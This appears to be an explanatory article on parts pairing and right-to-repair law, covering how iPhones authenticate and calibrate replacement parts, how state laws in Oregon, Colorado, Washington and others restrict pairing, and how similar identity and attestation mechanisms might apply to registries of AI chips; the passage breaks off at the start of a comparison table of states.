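# Right-to-repair laws, parts pairing and the identities of AI chips

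## What component binding and the right to repair are

In parts pairing, a manufacturer uses software to check the unique identifiers of a device's components and makes the device behave differently depending on the result. People usually demonstrate this by swapping the screens of two identical phones. In 2019 iFixit, a company that sells repair parts and tools and campaigns for repair laws, fitted iPhone 11s with working, days-old Apple screens from other iPhone 11s. On what was then the newest version of the phone's operating system, the phones displayed warnings about whether they had a genuine Apple display. They also lost True Tone, which matches the screen's colors to the light in the room.

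Two years later, iFixit found that the same swap had a worse effect on an iPhone 13. A screen from an identical new phone disabled Face ID, Apple's face-recognition login, although the face scanner is separate from the screen. An authorized technician could fix this in a few clicks by logging the repair on Apple's servers and matching the serial numbers of the phone and screen. Other repairers had to unsolder a tiny chip from the old screen and solder it onto the new one. Days after the press reported the problem, Apple promised a software update that would stop screen swaps from disabling Face ID. According to iFixit's *An Update on iPhone Repairability Scores*, owners of an iPhone 15 or later have been able since 2024 to install a screen from an identical phone and finish the repair with free software. The iPhone 13 case still illustrates the issue well because software alone could restore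 Face ID, which means the hardware had been capable of working all along.

The two screens differed only in their identifying numbers. Most components in an iPhone carry a digital identifier. iFixit gives the example of two front cameras for the iPhone 14, which are identical except for this identifier. A binding is a recorded or cryptographic link between one such component and one device, board, owner or place.

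### Recording, calibrating and gating

A device can use a part's identity to record which part it contains, to look up the settings the part needs, or to control whether the part works. Most disputes about pairing are about which of these the device is doing.

Recording is the mildest form of component binding. Valve lists the serial numbers of the Steam Deck's parts in the handheld game console's settings menu. Even iFixit's *How Parts Pairing Kills Independent Repair*, a polemic against pairing, welcomes this, because an exact inventory makes repairs easier. Apple keeps a similar list on its phones, with labels such as Genuine, Used and Unknown, and its *About genuine iPhone displays* says these labels do not affect the owner's use of the phone. But Apple also says an Unknown part might lower the phone's trade-in value, and a genuine screen can get that label if nobody links it to the phone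 after the repair.

No two light sensors or displays leave the factory exactly alike, so the manufacturer calibrates them by measuring each one and storing the corrections. Apple's *Longevity, by Design* (2024), a white paper defending the company's repair policy, gives True Tone as an example. The phone's software cannot interpret the light sensor's readings without the data for that particular display. Apple keeps the data on its servers and uses the serial number to look up the right set. The identifier has a technical purpose here, and a ban on reading it would make repairs worse. But the repair also depends on whoever holds the data. If the manufacturer gives it only to technicians under contract, or only for parts that it sold itself, a sound part will perform badly because the repairer cannot get the data.

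Gating makes a part's function depend on its identity. Microsoft paired the Xbox One's disc drive with the console's main board as an anti-piracy measure and said, in a statement quoted by iFixit, that only its factories could pair a new drive. A working drive from another Xbox was therefore useless as a spare. Repairers call a working original part taken from another device a donor part. Gating affects donor parts most because their identity numbers always differ from the ones the device expects.

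A good way to tell the three apart is to consider what changes when a working part has an identifier the device doesn't recognize. If only a menu entry changes, the device is recording. If the part works somewhat less well, on default settings, the device lacks calibration data. If the part or some unrelated function stops working, as Face ID did on the iPhone 13, the device is gating.

One piece of software often does several of these jobs. Apple's *iPhone Introduction*, part of its repair manuals, says that its post-repair tools transfer factory calibration values, link fingerprint and face sensors to the phone's security processor, and check for Activation Lock, the anti-theft lock that ties a phone to its owner's account. Apple has also used calibration as a penalty. Its white paper announced that the company would restrict calibration for a part from a phone that its owner had locked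 or reported lost. The effect of leaving calibration unfinished varies by model. On most iPhones an uncalibrated camera still works, perhaps less well, but Apple has set the iPhone 18 Pro's software to keep the camera off until somebody finishes the repair or restores the phone, according to *Use Repair Assistant to finish an iPhone or iPad repair*.

The case for gating is strongest for parts that keep the device secure. A doctored fingerprint sensor might let a stranger into the phone, and Apple gives this as its reason for disabling authentication when a repairer fits a third-party Face ID or Touch ID sensor. (In 2024 it said these were the only third-party parts it disables.) iFixit replies that many phones already require a PIN or password before they accept a fingerprint, so an owner who has entered it could safely approve the new sensor too. Google publishes a tool that lets anyone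 re-pair the fingerprint sensor of its Pixel phones, and iFixit infers that access to such software cannot be a serious security risk. That goes a little far, since publishing the tool shows that Google found the risk acceptable, not that the risk is small. But the tool does show that a manufacturer can keep a gate and still let the owner open it, so whether a gate should exist is a separate question from who controls it.

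Definitions of "pairing" differ on whether it includes restricting replacement parts. Apple's white paper defines it only as the use of software to identify parts through a unique identifier. By that definition, the Steam Deck's settings menu is probably parts pairing, and hardly anyone could object to that menu. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *Navigating the ‘Right to Repair’ Landscape in 2026* (2026) says that pairing links a part to a device so that a replacement will not fully function until someone authorizes it with proprietary tools. People who defend pairing tend to be thinking of the identifier, while people who attack it tend to be thinking of the restriction on replacements.

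### Keys, certificates, attestation and revocation

A serial number is a weak identity, because anyone who can read it can usually copy it. Phone repairers with the right tool routinely copy the old screen's number into the new screen's memory instead of moving the chip across. This is mostly harmless for a phone screen, but it would be a serious weakness in a device whose location matters to a government, since a smuggler could give one unit the number of another.

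Cryptography fixes this by replacing the number with a secret that the device can use without revealing. The device holds a private key, a very large number that never leaves it, and anyone can have the matching public key. The device uses the private key to compute a signature for a message, a string of digits that fits only that message. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, but nobody can feasibly produce a valid one without the private key, or work out the private key from the public one. To test a device, a checker sends it a new random number and checks the signed reply. An impostor can't reuse a recorded reply, because the number is different each time.

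This test proves that the device holds the private key belonging to some public key. To establish which device it is, the checker also needs a certificate, a signed record that links a public key to a particular device. The manufacturer normally issues the certificate at the factory and signs it with its own key. A checker who trusts the manufacturer's public key can then recognize every device the manufacturer has certified. The certificate contains only what the signer knew on the day of signing, so a checker who wants to know who owns the device now, where it is or which board it is on needs a separate record or a new certificate.

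Attestation extends the same machinery by having the device sign a statement about its identity and the software it runs, which another party then checks. As the device starts up, it computes a short digital fingerprint of each layer of its software, and later signs these fingerprints together with a random number from the checker. Changing even one line of code changes the fingerprint, so the checker can detect altered software by comparing the fingerprints with those of approved versions. Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* points out that advanced AI chips already have a feature of this kind and argues that regulators could build location checks on it.

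The issuer can also revoke a certificate, after which checkers no longer accept the identity. Issuers typically publish a list of revoked certificates for checkers to consult. An issuer may have good reason to revoke a certificate, such as when the device has been stolen or someone has extracted its private key and is using it to make other devices pass as the original. Revocation doesn't change the hardware, and its effect on the owner depends on how others use the identity. If they only keep a record, the chip is listed as revoked but continues to work. If the chip's own software requires a valid certificate before it will run, revocation in effect lets the issuer disable the chip remotely.

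The same certificate can be used for gating or for recording. Either way, whoever holds the signing key decides which devices have an identity and whether a repaired device gets a new one. Re-enrollment means entering a repaired, moved or resold component in the record again, with a new binding and, where necessary, a new certificate. If only the manufacturer can re-enroll components, an independent repairer (a person or business that repairs devices without a contract with the manufacturer) can repair a machine flawlessly and still return it without a recognized identity.

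### What repair laws require

The right to repair is the idea that people who own a product, and the repairers they choose, should be able to get what they need to fix it. *Unlocking the Right to Repair* (2026), a survey by the law firm Faegre Drinker, traces the movement to independent car mechanics who wanted access to manufacturers' diagnostic systems more than 20 years ago. The survey counts 13 U.S. states with some kind of repair law, while *Learn About the Right to Repair*, from the advocacy group The Repair Association, counts ten. The numbers differ mostly because the survey includes Maine and Massachusetts, whose laws cover only cars, and Maryland, whose law covers only powered wheelchairs.

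These laws differ a good deal in detail, but their core requirement is that manufacturers give owners and independent repairers access to parts, tools, diagnostic software and documentation, usually on "fair and reasonable terms". That generally means terms close to those the manufacturer gives its authorized repairers. Manufacturers have long argued that limiting access protects intellectual property, safety and the integrity of warranties.

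A duty to supply parts may be all a repairer needs to fix a cracked hinge or replace a worn battery in an older device, but it helps much less against parts pairing. The law firm Reinhart's *Oregon Passes Right to Repair Law* explains that even when a part is physically replaceable, the device may work properly only if the part came from the manufacturer and has the manufacturer's validation. This is perhaps manageable for a repairer who buys every part from the manufacturer and gets the pairing software with it, but not for one who uses donor or third-party parts, which the supply duty does not cover. The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1596* (2024), for instance, defines a part as a replacement component that the manufacturer makes available, and it does not oblige a manufacturer to provide parts that it has stopped making. Donor parts may therefore be the only original parts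 left for an old enough model, so pairing matters most after the duty to supply has ended.

Access to the pairing tool, even as a free download, doesn't guarantee that a repair will work, because a server run by the manufacturer can still reject the part. Oregon therefore added a separate clause that forbids manufacturers from using pairing to block or degrade a working part or to display misleading warnings about it.

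### Identities for AI chips

Regulators and treaty bodies, which have no counterpart in phone repair, may need to identify AI chips, the processors on which companies train and run large AI models. A governance identity is a chip identity that they rely on to know which chip they are dealing with, who holds it and where it is. It is meant to help them find chips that have been smuggled past export controls, resold in secret or gathered in an undeclared data center. Most proposals start from a chip registry, a record of individual chips with their holders and locations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) would have owners register their chips with a central regulator and update the entry at every sale, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would add the declared use and begin the record at the factory. *Hardware-Level Governance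 of AI Compute* (2026) compares such a record, kept until the chip's destruction, to the accounting that states apply to nuclear material. Because a registry depends on owners reporting accurately, other proposals check location directly. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) describes a method in which trusted servers send the chip a challenge, and the delay before its signed reply limits how far away it can be. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reported in November that the U.S. Congress was considering whether to include a location-verification bill, the Chip Security Act, in the annual defense bill.

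A registry of this kind is a form of recording, like a phone's settings menu but on a larger scale. Some proposals also include gating. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that governments could require chips to attest securely to their location to function, because an owner could otherwise switch the mechanism off. Under such a rule, a repair that broke the attestation would also stop the chip, and the repairer would depend on whoever could restore the attestation, most likely the manufacturer.

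The model bill in The Repair Association's *Right to Repair Legislation* bans parts pairing, calls for repair tools that work offline, and would let people obtain parts and tools without giving a serial number or proving ownership. But a chip registry needs serial numbers and owners, and a location check needs a connection. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because a regulator needs to know that the chip on the repaired board is the one in the record, and has no obvious interest in who did the repair. It is unclear whether a chip can stay identifiable in practice without its maker deciding who may repair it.

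## How a phone checks its parts, and what happens after a repair

Apple began pairing parts in 2013 to protect Touch ID, the new fingerprint sensor in the iPhone 5s. Apple says in its white paper that it extended the practice as third-party parts such as batteries flooded the market. An iPhone now recognizes most of its parts by serial number, but it authenticates the fingerprint and face sensors with cryptographic keys.

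### Comparing serial numbers

A part such as a screen carries its serial number in a small memory chip. The phone reads this number and compares it with the expected number. TechFinitive's *Is the iPhone 16 Apple’s most repairable phone?* describes the screen's number as paired with the handset's own. Tests by iFixit indicate that the list of expected numbers goes with the logic board (the main circuit board). When its technicians swapped the logic boards of two identical iPhones, the phone listed its screen, battery and cameras as replacements, although only the board had changed. When they put the original board back, the repair history disappeared. Either the board stores the list or Apple's servers keep it under the board's identity.

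The phone uses Apple's servers mostly after a repair, when it downloads the factory calibration data for its new part. Apple argues that storing the data centrally makes repairs cheaper and quicker, and that a part with a failed memory chip would otherwise lose its calibration. But nobody can finish such a repair without connecting to Apple's servers. In the same session, the phone checks whether the part came from a locked phone. Apple also updates its record of the device, which it uses for safety analysis and to improve its products, according to its *iPhone Parts and Service History*.

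If all the numbers match, the phone works as usual and its settings menu shows no repair history. If a number differs and Apple has data for the part, the menu shows "Finish Repair" beside the part until somebody runs the calibration. Afterwards it shows "Genuine" for a new part or "Used" for a donor part. If Apple has no data, as with third-party parts, the phone uses default settings or the ones it already has, and labels the part "Unknown".

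If a phone can't reach Apple's servers, the repair remains unfinished. Most parts still work in this state, but Face ID, Touch ID and the iPhone 18 Pro's camera stay off, as they would after a refusal from Apple.

### Authenticating the fingerprint and face sensors

Repairers can copy serial numbers, so the fingerprint and face sensors used to unlock the phone need a stronger check. These sensors send their data to the Secure Enclave, a separate security processor on the logic board that stores the owner's fingerprint and face data and decides whether a new scan matches.

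Apple's *Biometric security* describes how this works for a built-in fingerprint sensor. At the factory, Apple puts the same secret key into the sensor and the phone's Secure Enclave, using a different key for each pair. To open a connection, each side sends the other a random key encrypted with the shared key. They combine the two random keys into a session key, which they use to encrypt and authenticate the fingerprint scans. The phone's main processor passes the scans to the Secure Enclave but cannot read them.

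A donor sensor fails this check even if it is genuine and undamaged, because its key matches a different phone's Secure Enclave. Copying a serial number onto it doesn't help, since the Secure Enclave relies on the key. Face ID applies the same idea to images. Its camera digitally signs each set of pictures and depth maps before sending them, varies their order at random, and projects a pattern of infrared dots specific to that device. These measures should prevent a recording of someone's face from another camera from unlocking the phone.

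After a repair, Apple's software has to link the new sensor to the Secure Enclave, which presumably lets the two authenticate each other. Apple defends its control of this step by citing researchers who used external hardware to defeat three PC fingerprint readers in 2023.

Repairers answer that the check also blocks harmless repairs. In *iOS 18 and the Ongoing Battle with Parts Pairing*, the independent repair shop iPad Rehab describes an iPhone that kept restarting after a drop of water damaged its flood illuminator, the small infrared lamp that lights the face for Face ID. The shop fitted a working lamp from another iPhone, but Face ID failed on both iOS 17.5 and the newly finished iOS 18. The lamp alone cost about $15, but Apple sold it only with a screen, for $276. The privacy argument is weaker for a lamp than for a camera because a lamp records nothing, but it still has some force,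 since Face ID probably relies on controlled infrared light to tell a face from a photograph.

### What a swap costs, part by part

Apple has changed these rules often, sometimes with a new model and sometimes with a software update. MacRumors' *iPhone 12 Camera Repairs Require Apple's Proprietary System Configuration Tool* (2020) reported iFixit's finding that a camera moved between two iPhone 12s seemed fine when the owner opened the camera app, but then would not switch to the ultrawide lens, worked only in some modes and occasionally froze. Before that, repairers had generally found cameras easy to swap.

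The table compares the older behavior with the current behavior. Its entries for donor parts come mainly from Apple's *Parts Support for iPhone*, which lists the used parts that each model from the iPhone 15 to the iPhone 17 accepts. Its entries for third-party screens and batteries also draw on tests by REWA, which sells parts and so has an interest in the results.

| Part | Swap without Apple's software, before the 2024 changes | Donor part now (iPhone 15 and later) | Third-party part now |
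|---|---|---|---|
| Screen | iPhone 11 (2019): warning, no True Tone. iPhone 13 (2021): also no Face ID, until an update. iPhone 15 (on iOS 17): warning, no True Tone | Full function after calibration | Works, with True Tone since late 2024 but no factory calibration |
| Battery | iPhone 15 (on iOS 17): warning, no battery-health reading | Health reading after calibration | Health reading, with a notice that Apple can't verify it |
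| Rear camera | iPhone 12 (2020): no ultrawide lens, some modes unusable, occasional freezing | Works, perhaps less well until calibrated. iPhone 18 Pro: off until somebody finishes the repair or restores the phone | Works as well as the part allows, under Apple's stated policy |
| Front camera and Face ID | iPhone 15 (September 2024, on the first release of iOS 18): blank camera image, no Face ID | iPhone 15: camera may need a factory restore. iPhone 16 and 17: Face ID works after calibration | Camera works, Face ID stays off |
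| Touch ID | From the iPhone 5s (2013): no fingerprint login | Off until Apple's software links the sensor | Button works, fingerprint login stays off |
| Logic board | iPhone 15 (on iOS 17): warnings for the other parts, no True Tone or battery health | Labeled Unverified, may lose Apple Pay. Not on Apple's list of accepted used parts | Not applicable |

The logic board is the hardest part to replace because so many other parts are bound to it. A new one from Apple needs a separate program, System Configuration, which also assigns the phone a region so that its radio complies with local rules. If that program fails, the repairer has to contact Apple's parts store. Apple no longer asks for a phone's serial number when it sells most parts, but it still requires it for repairs that involve a logic board.

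### What Apple changed in 2024

Apple began selling parts to the public in 2022. According to iFixit, customers who bought a part then had to call or chat with Apple's staff, give the phone's identification number and the invoice number, and accept terms that iFixit considered invasive. The staff then paired the part remotely. Apple says it updated the process in 2023 so that people could calibrate parts without contacting it, but iFixit was still describing the call as compulsory until September 2024. A part taken from another phone could not be paired through this system because it came with no invoice.

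Apple (2024) announced in April that this would change later that year. Owners and independent repairers would be able to calibrate used original parts on the phone itself, and the parts history would distinguish new parts from used. Apple also said it would extend Activation Lock, its anti-theft lock, to individual parts.

The result was Repair Assistant, which arrived with iOS 18 in September 2024. MacRumors' *iOS 18 Includes 'Repair Assistant' For Configuring Genuine Apple Replacement Parts* (2024) noted that it also works on parts fitted before the update. The owner of a phone that listed an original battery as "unknown" could therefore finally register it. The software runs on the phone without involving Apple's staff, but the calibration data still comes from Apple's servers, and Notebookcheck reported that users first had to agree to send Apple the phone's identifying data.

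Older phones gained much less. iFixit found that with the new software, people repairing an iPhone 12, 13 or 14 with parts bought from Apple no longer had to call the company, but donor and third-party parts still didn't fully work. In a later post on iFixit's forum, *After camera replacement, camera pairing gives an error*, Ferreira described an iPhone 14 Pro on iOS 18.5 that lost both Face ID and its front camera after a replacement. Both worked again with the original part, whose lens was damaged. This fits iFixit's finding, but it is one owner's report and doesn't rule out a faulty part.

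### A donor repair from start to finish

Carsten Frauenheim, an engineer at iFixit, tried Repair Assistant the week Apple released it. He updated two iPhone 15s to iOS 18 and swapped their logic boards. This tests all the other parts at once, because each board is then connected to parts from the other phone.

The phone started normally, and its settings menu listed all the parts as replaced and prompted Frauenheim to finish the repair. To do this, an owner opens the parts history and taps a button that restarts the phone in diagnostics mode, where Repair Assistant runs. His first two attempts ended in network errors. On the third, the phone restarted but calibrated nothing, and on the fourth it got stuck on a white loading screen. He suspected the office Wi-Fi, which requires users to log in through a web page, because diagnostics mode didn't seem able to display the page. Repair Assistant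 worked on a different network. Apple now warns that it doesn't support networks with login pages. It also requires the latest version of iOS and a battery charged above 20 percent.

Repair Assistant then calibrated the back glass and the rear camera. It showed the screen and battery as locked to an Apple account, even though the same account owned both phones, and unlocked them when Frauenheim logged in. Face ID failed. The software listed it as needing calibration but offered no way to calibrate it, and the front camera produced only a blank image in normal use. He put the original board back, swapped just the front camera, and got the same result.

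His colleague Shahram Mokhtari had more trouble with two iPhone 15 Pros. Each time he tried to calibrate, the phone restarted, and he could stop the loop only by putting the original board back. Most repairers can't do that, because the original part is broken.

Some of these faults were temporary. When iFixit later tested the iPhone 16, it called the experience seamless, and it concluded that an iPhone 15 could now regain full function after almost any repair with donor parts. The Face ID failure seems to have been a limit of the iPhone 15 itself. In its April announcement, Apple promised support for used face and fingerprint sensors only on "future iPhone releases". Its current list fits that, since it includes Face ID with a donor camera for the iPhone 16 and 17, but only the camera for the iPhone 15, which may need a factory restore. Someone repeating Frauenheim's repair on an iPhone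 16 today should also regain Face ID.

### Locked donor parts

Frauenheim could easily log in to unlock the screen and battery because iFixit owned both phones. A shop that buys broken phones for parts usually doesn't know the previous owner's password. According to Android Authority, the shop would see a message that the part is "Locked To Owner" and a request for that person's Apple account details. If nobody can supply them, Apple won't service the part under warranty or accept the phone for trade-in.

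Apple says that customers and police asked for Activation Lock, and that extending it to parts makes it less profitable to steal phones and strip them. Refurbishers reply that most of the locked devices they see aren't stolen. People forget to turn the lock off before they sell or donate a phone, so working devices go to the shredder. John Bumstead, who refurbishes MacBooks, told iFixit that every part inside a locked device is now "condemned to death". Until 2024, refurbishers could still harvest those parts.

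This probably overstates the problem for screens and batteries. Apple says it restricts the calibration of locked parts, so a locked screen should still light up and respond to touch, though the buyer loses some picture quality and resale value. But Face ID and the camera of an iPhone 18 Pro don't work at all without calibration, so Bumstead is about right in those cases. An honest repairer therefore has to get the lock removed while the seller can still be reached. Apple could address much of the complaint by providing a way to clear locks on phones that nobody has reported lost or stolen, but it would then have to decide whose claims to accept.

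### What third-party parts still lack

Apple says that it carries out less than a third of out-of-warranty repairs and that most out-of-warranty repairs use third-party parts. It cites its share of repairs to show that pairing isn't meant to push customers toward its own service. The wide use of third-party parts implies that Apple's rules for them affect more people than its rules for donor parts do.

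True Tone was the best-known restriction. Apple's white paper explained that the phone switched the feature off because no default calibration would suit every third-party screen. iFixit's *Apple Finally Promises to Enable Third Party Parts Mostly* answered that removing a feature from a working screen disables part of it, which laws passed that year in Oregon and Colorado would forbid. In the same white paper, Apple promised to let owners turn True Tone on and accept whatever quality they got. After the update, REWA found that True Tone worked on all the third-party screens it tried. Apple had therefore blocked the feature because it had made a decision about quality for owners, not because of a technical limit.

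Apple had a better reason for hiding battery health. It said that some third-party batteries sold as new were used ones with readings altered to hide their age. An owner who trusts a false reading is arguably worse off than one who has no reading. But hiding the figure also put batteries with accurate readings at a disadvantage, and since late 2024 the phone has shown it with a warning that Apple can't verify it. In REWA's test, the third-party batteries all showed 100 percent health, the expected reading for both a new battery and a used one altered to look new.

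Repair Assistant can't finish a repair that uses a third-party part, so the phone's history still labels the part as unknown or unverified. Apple defends the labels as protection for people who buy second-hand phones. iFixit had complained that the old warnings scared owners away from repair, but it found the new menu "more informative than scary". The phone also still shows notifications after a repair. The white paper described only one, while Apple's current support page describes a second one five days later.

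A third-party face or fingerprint sensor still cannot unlock the phone, and no third-party part gets factory calibration. Apple can't supply that calibration because it never measured the part. It could in principle let other manufacturers upload their own measurements, or let repairers calibrate parts themselves. Either would remove most of the remaining difference between third-party and Apple screens and cameras.

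### Current iPhones

iFixit's repairability scores give a rough measure of how much pairing has eased. In 2023 it began counting pairing against a phone and cut the iPhone 14 from 7 out of 10 to 4. The iPhone 15 Pro Max also got a 4, with what HotHardware's *iPhone 15 Pro Max Slammed In Teardown Analysis* quoted as a "great design undermined by parts pairing". After Repair Assistant arrived, iFixit raised the iPhone 15 models to 7. The hardware hadn't changed, so pairing had been worth about three points.

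Scores have stayed around that level since. The iPhone 17 Pro earned a 7, according to MacRumors' *iPhone 17 Pro Teardown Reveals Apple's New Approach to Thermal Management* (2025). The iPhone Air provisionally earned a 7 too, and AppleInsider's *iPhone Air teardown shows how Apple pulled off the thin design* described its parts pairing as still present but less restrictive. The iPhone 18 Pro also got a 7, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *iFixit为苹果iPhone 18 Pro打出7分可维修性评分* (2026).

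The scores also cover factors unrelated to software. The folding iPhone Duo got only 5, according to TechRadar's *'For a first attempt, Apple has done well'*, largely because its inner screen and hinge take so much work to replace. Repairing a damaged screen out of warranty costs $999 (Chamberlain, 2026, *iPhone Duo Teardown*). Prices like this are a large part of why repairers want donor parts.

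The iPhone 18 Pro's camera goes against the general trend. A year earlier, Apple's repair manual *iPhone 17 Pro Camera* only recommended running Repair Assistant after a replacement, but on the 18 Pro, Apple requires either that or a restore. The new camera is also more likely to need replacing. Its adjustable aperture has six moving blades, each about as thin as a human hair, and Chamberlain (2026), in *Inside the Tiny Unfixable Eye*, warned that more moving parts generally mean more failures. Repairing a stuck blade isn't realistic, so the usual remedy will probably be a new camera module. The repairer can run Repair Assistant if the module is original, but Apple has no calibration data for third-party modules, so the owner of a phone with one would presumably have to restore it, which normally means erasing the phone and reinstalling its software.

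## What U.S. state repair laws forbid, and which machines they cover

Oregon, Colorado, Washington, Texas, Connecticut and Kansas all require manufacturers to supply parts, tools and documentation for at least some electronics. Only Oregon, Colorado and Washington also limit what a device may do when it detects a part it doesn't recognize. A manufacturer that disables a working replacement camera until someone runs the manufacturer's software may be breaking the law in those three states, but probably not in the others.

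Oregon's House passed Senate Bill 1596 by 42 votes to 13 in March 2024. Consumer Reports' *Oregon State Legislature passes landmark right to repair bill* described it as the first bill in the country to prevent parts pairing. Colorado and Washington later adopted most of its wording, so the Oregon text is the best guide to what a pairing ban covers.

### Oregon's three prohibitions

The act defines parts pairing as neutrally as Apple's white paper does, so that any use of software to identify parts by a unique identifier counts. But the Oregon Legislative Assembly did not ban the practice itself. It banned three uses of it. A manufacturer may not use pairing to:

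- prevent or inhibit an owner or independent repairer from installing a working part or enabling its function, even if the manufacturer hasn't approved the part
- reduce the functionality or performance of the device
- make the device show misleading alerts about unidentified parts that the owner can't immediately dismiss

The first prohibition protects the replacement part, and the second protects the rest of the device. For example, when a new screen disabled Face ID on the iPhone 13, the screen still worked, so the second prohibition would have fit the case better. The third is narrower than in an earlier version of the bill, which the Oregon Legislative Assembly summarized as barring "unnecessary" alerts. Manufacturers may now show unnecessary warnings if they are accurate.

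In Oregon, a business counts as an independent repairer only if it has a credential such as the computer industry's A+ certificate, or another that the manufacturer accepts. This matters when a shop wants to order parts or tools in its own name. It matters much less for the pairing ban, which also protects owners, because a phone can't detect whether its owner or a shop did the repair.

The ban covers equipment "manufactured for the first time", and first sold or used in Oregon, after January 1, 2025. The phrase almost certainly refers to models, since a factory makes each unit only once. The ban therefore covers the iPhone 17 but not the iPhone 16, which went on sale in 2024. The duty to supply parts and tools starts earlier, covering phones from July 2021 onward and other electronics from July 2015 onward.

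The definition of consumer electronic equipment adds a further delay. A product meets the definition only if people in Oregon buy or use it at least a year after its first manufacture and first sale there. Read literally, this exempts each new model from the whole act, including the pairing ban, for a year. The manufacturer of a phone launched in the fall of 2026 could then block parts until the fall of 2027. The legislature may have meant only to give manufacturers time to stock spare parts, but it put the delay in a definition that every clause relies on.

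### Four common features under Oregon's law

**Calibration** itself is clearly lawful. The act defines tools to include software that pairs a new part or calibrates its functions, and a manufacturer that gives such software to authorized shops must also offer it to owners and independent repairers free of charge.

The law is harder to apply to third-party parts. If a screen looks slightly worse because nobody has measured it, pairing hasn't reduced the phone's performance, and the manufacturer probably hasn't broken the law. If the phone switches off a feature that would have worked on default settings, as Apple's phones did with True Tone until late 2024, the second prohibition probably applies. The iPhone 18 Pro's camera, which stays off until somebody finishes the repair or restores the phone, falls between these cases. Apple could argue that the owner has two ways to turn the camera on,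 and that an uncalibrated camera isn't a working part. But the act covers software that merely inhibits a repair, and making the owner erase the phone to use its new camera seems to do that. A court would probably side with the owner if the camera took acceptable pictures after the restore, since this would show that it never needed the calibration to work.

**Online approval** is clearly unlawful if the server can reject a working part because it came from another phone or another manufacturer. Its legality is uncertain if the server approves every working part and the repairer only needs a connection. The act doesn't mention internet connections, but it requires the manufacturer to provide its tools without impeding their efficient use. A repairer could argue that online approval does impede it if they have no suitable network or the phone's manufacturer has shut down the server.

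The act leaves a gap around **theft locks**. It doesn't require a manufacturer to supply tools that would override an owner's anti-theft measure without the owner's permission, so Apple can refuse to unlock a phone for a stranger. But that exemption limits only what a manufacturer must supply. It doesn't mention the pairing ban, which arguably covers a screen taken from a locked phone, because the screen is a working part that software prevents the new owner from fully using. The legislature wrote an explicit exception to the ban that lets manufacturers use pairing to reduce a battery's functionality after a "thermal event" such as overheating, but it wrote none for stolen parts.

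The manufacturer can reasonably reply that the previous owner set the lock and the software merely carries out that owner's wishes. The bill's history also helps the manufacturer slightly, because a Senate committee removed the original bill's requirement that manufacturers supply whatever a repairer needed to reset a security lock disabled during a repair (Reiley, 2024, *SB 1596 A Staff Measure Summary*). Locks on whole phones are therefore clearly lawful, but it is uncertain whether locks on individual parts are.

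**Parts-history notices** are mostly lawful. An accurate list in a settings menu doesn't block a part, degrade the phone or count as an alert. A notice breaks the third prohibition only if it is misleading and the owner can't dismiss it immediately, so a false warning that the owner can swipe away is allowed. Apple's "Unknown" label on a genuine screen that nobody has linked to the phone is probably lawful too, even if it lowers the phone's trade-in value.

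Fingerprint and face sensors don't clearly belong to any of these groups. *SB 1596 A Staff Measure Summary* (Brennan, 2024) shows that the House committee discussed how the bill would apply to biometric identification, but the committee didn't amend the bill. The final text has no exception for biometric parts. Disabling fingerprint login after someone fits a third-party sensor therefore looks unlawful on a plain reading, unless a court accepts that a sensor doesn't work if the phone can't authenticate it.

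### Exemptions and penalties in Oregon

Oregon's act exempts motor vehicles, medical devices, heating and cooling equipment, solar power systems, farm and construction machinery, video game consoles and electric toothbrushes. Because consoles are exempt, the act's ban would not cover Microsoft's Xbox One, the best-known case of a paired disc drive, or any successor to it. The act also exempts products that no retailer has ever offered to consumers.

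No one has yet been penalized for breaking the pairing ban, because the enforcement clause covers only violations on or after July 1, 2027. From then on, the Attorney General can investigate violations and ask a court for an injunction or a penalty of up to $1,000 for each day that a violation continues. The maximum penalty is about $365,000 a year, which is small for a large phone manufacturer, so the injunction is the more serious threat. The Attorney General can act only after a consumer complains, so a repair shop with a grievance may need to find a customer willing to file a complaint.

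### Colorado, Washington, Texas, Connecticut and Kansas

The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 24-1121* (2024) repeats the three prohibitions but resolves some of the uncertainties in Oregon's law. It expressly allows equipment to use pairing to record, catalog and display information about its repairs. It also allows pairing for "standalone" biometric parts used for authentication, if the manufacturer doesn't bundle them with commonly replaced parts such as screens, keyboards, ports or batteries. It is stricter than Oregon's law about misleading alerts, which it bans "particularly" if the owner can't dismiss them. That wording suggests that a misleading alert is unlawful even if the owner can dismiss it.

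Apple sold the Face ID lamp in iPad Rehab's water-damaged iPhone only together with a screen. If a manufacturer sold a lamp that way for a model new enough for Colorado's ban, the lamp might count as "bundled" and lose the exception. A manufacturer that wants to keep pairing its biometric parts therefore has a reason to design and sell them separately, which would also make those repairs cheaper.

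The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 1483* (2025) has the same biometric exception and, like Oregon's act, applies only to household products. Its grace period for new products is 180 days instead of a year. The bill passed the House 94 to 1 and the Senate 48 to 1. Some manufacturers had dropped their opposition by then, and GeekWire's *Washington governor signs right to repair law giving consumers more control* names Microsoft among them.

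Oregon and Colorado exempt game consoles from their repair laws entirely. Washington's act, perhaps by accident, exempts them only from the requirement to supply parts, tools and documentation, so its ban on parts pairing still applies. A company that launched a new console there with a disc drive that only its own factories could pair might well break the law.

The supply rules in the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* (2025) don't prevent a manufacturer from "requiring remote authorization or an Internet connection" before an owner or independent repairer uses a part or tool. The manufacturer still has to offer its pairing software to independent repairers on fair terms. But the law's definition of a replacement part covers only parts that the manufacturer makes available, so a repairer who reuses a screen from a broken phone has no protection if the server doesn't authorize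 it. A manufacturer can also avoid supplying anything by refunding the original buyer's purchase price.

The Kansas Legislature's *House Bill No. 2700* (2026) follows the Texas text closely, including the clause on authorization. According to the introduced version, a consultant requested the bill on behalf of a consulting group and Garmin, which makes navigation devices and smartwatches. The Texas definition of a tool includes software that "pairs" a part, while the Kansas definition has "repairs", which may be a slip. The difference probably has no practical effect, because both definitions also include anything else that a device needs to return to full working order.

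The Connecticut General Assembly's *Repair of Consumer Goods* (2026) requires manufacturers to provide pairing and calibration software free of charge and without obstacles to its use, but it neither bans pairing nor expressly allows remote authorization. Manufacturers must supply parts, tools and documentation for at least three years after the last unit leaves the factory if the product's wholesale price is $50 to $100, and for at least five years if the price is higher. The pairing software must be available for the same period, but the law doesn't stop a device from rejecting a part afterwards.

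| State | Ban on pairing | Equipment covered | Main dates | Enforcer |
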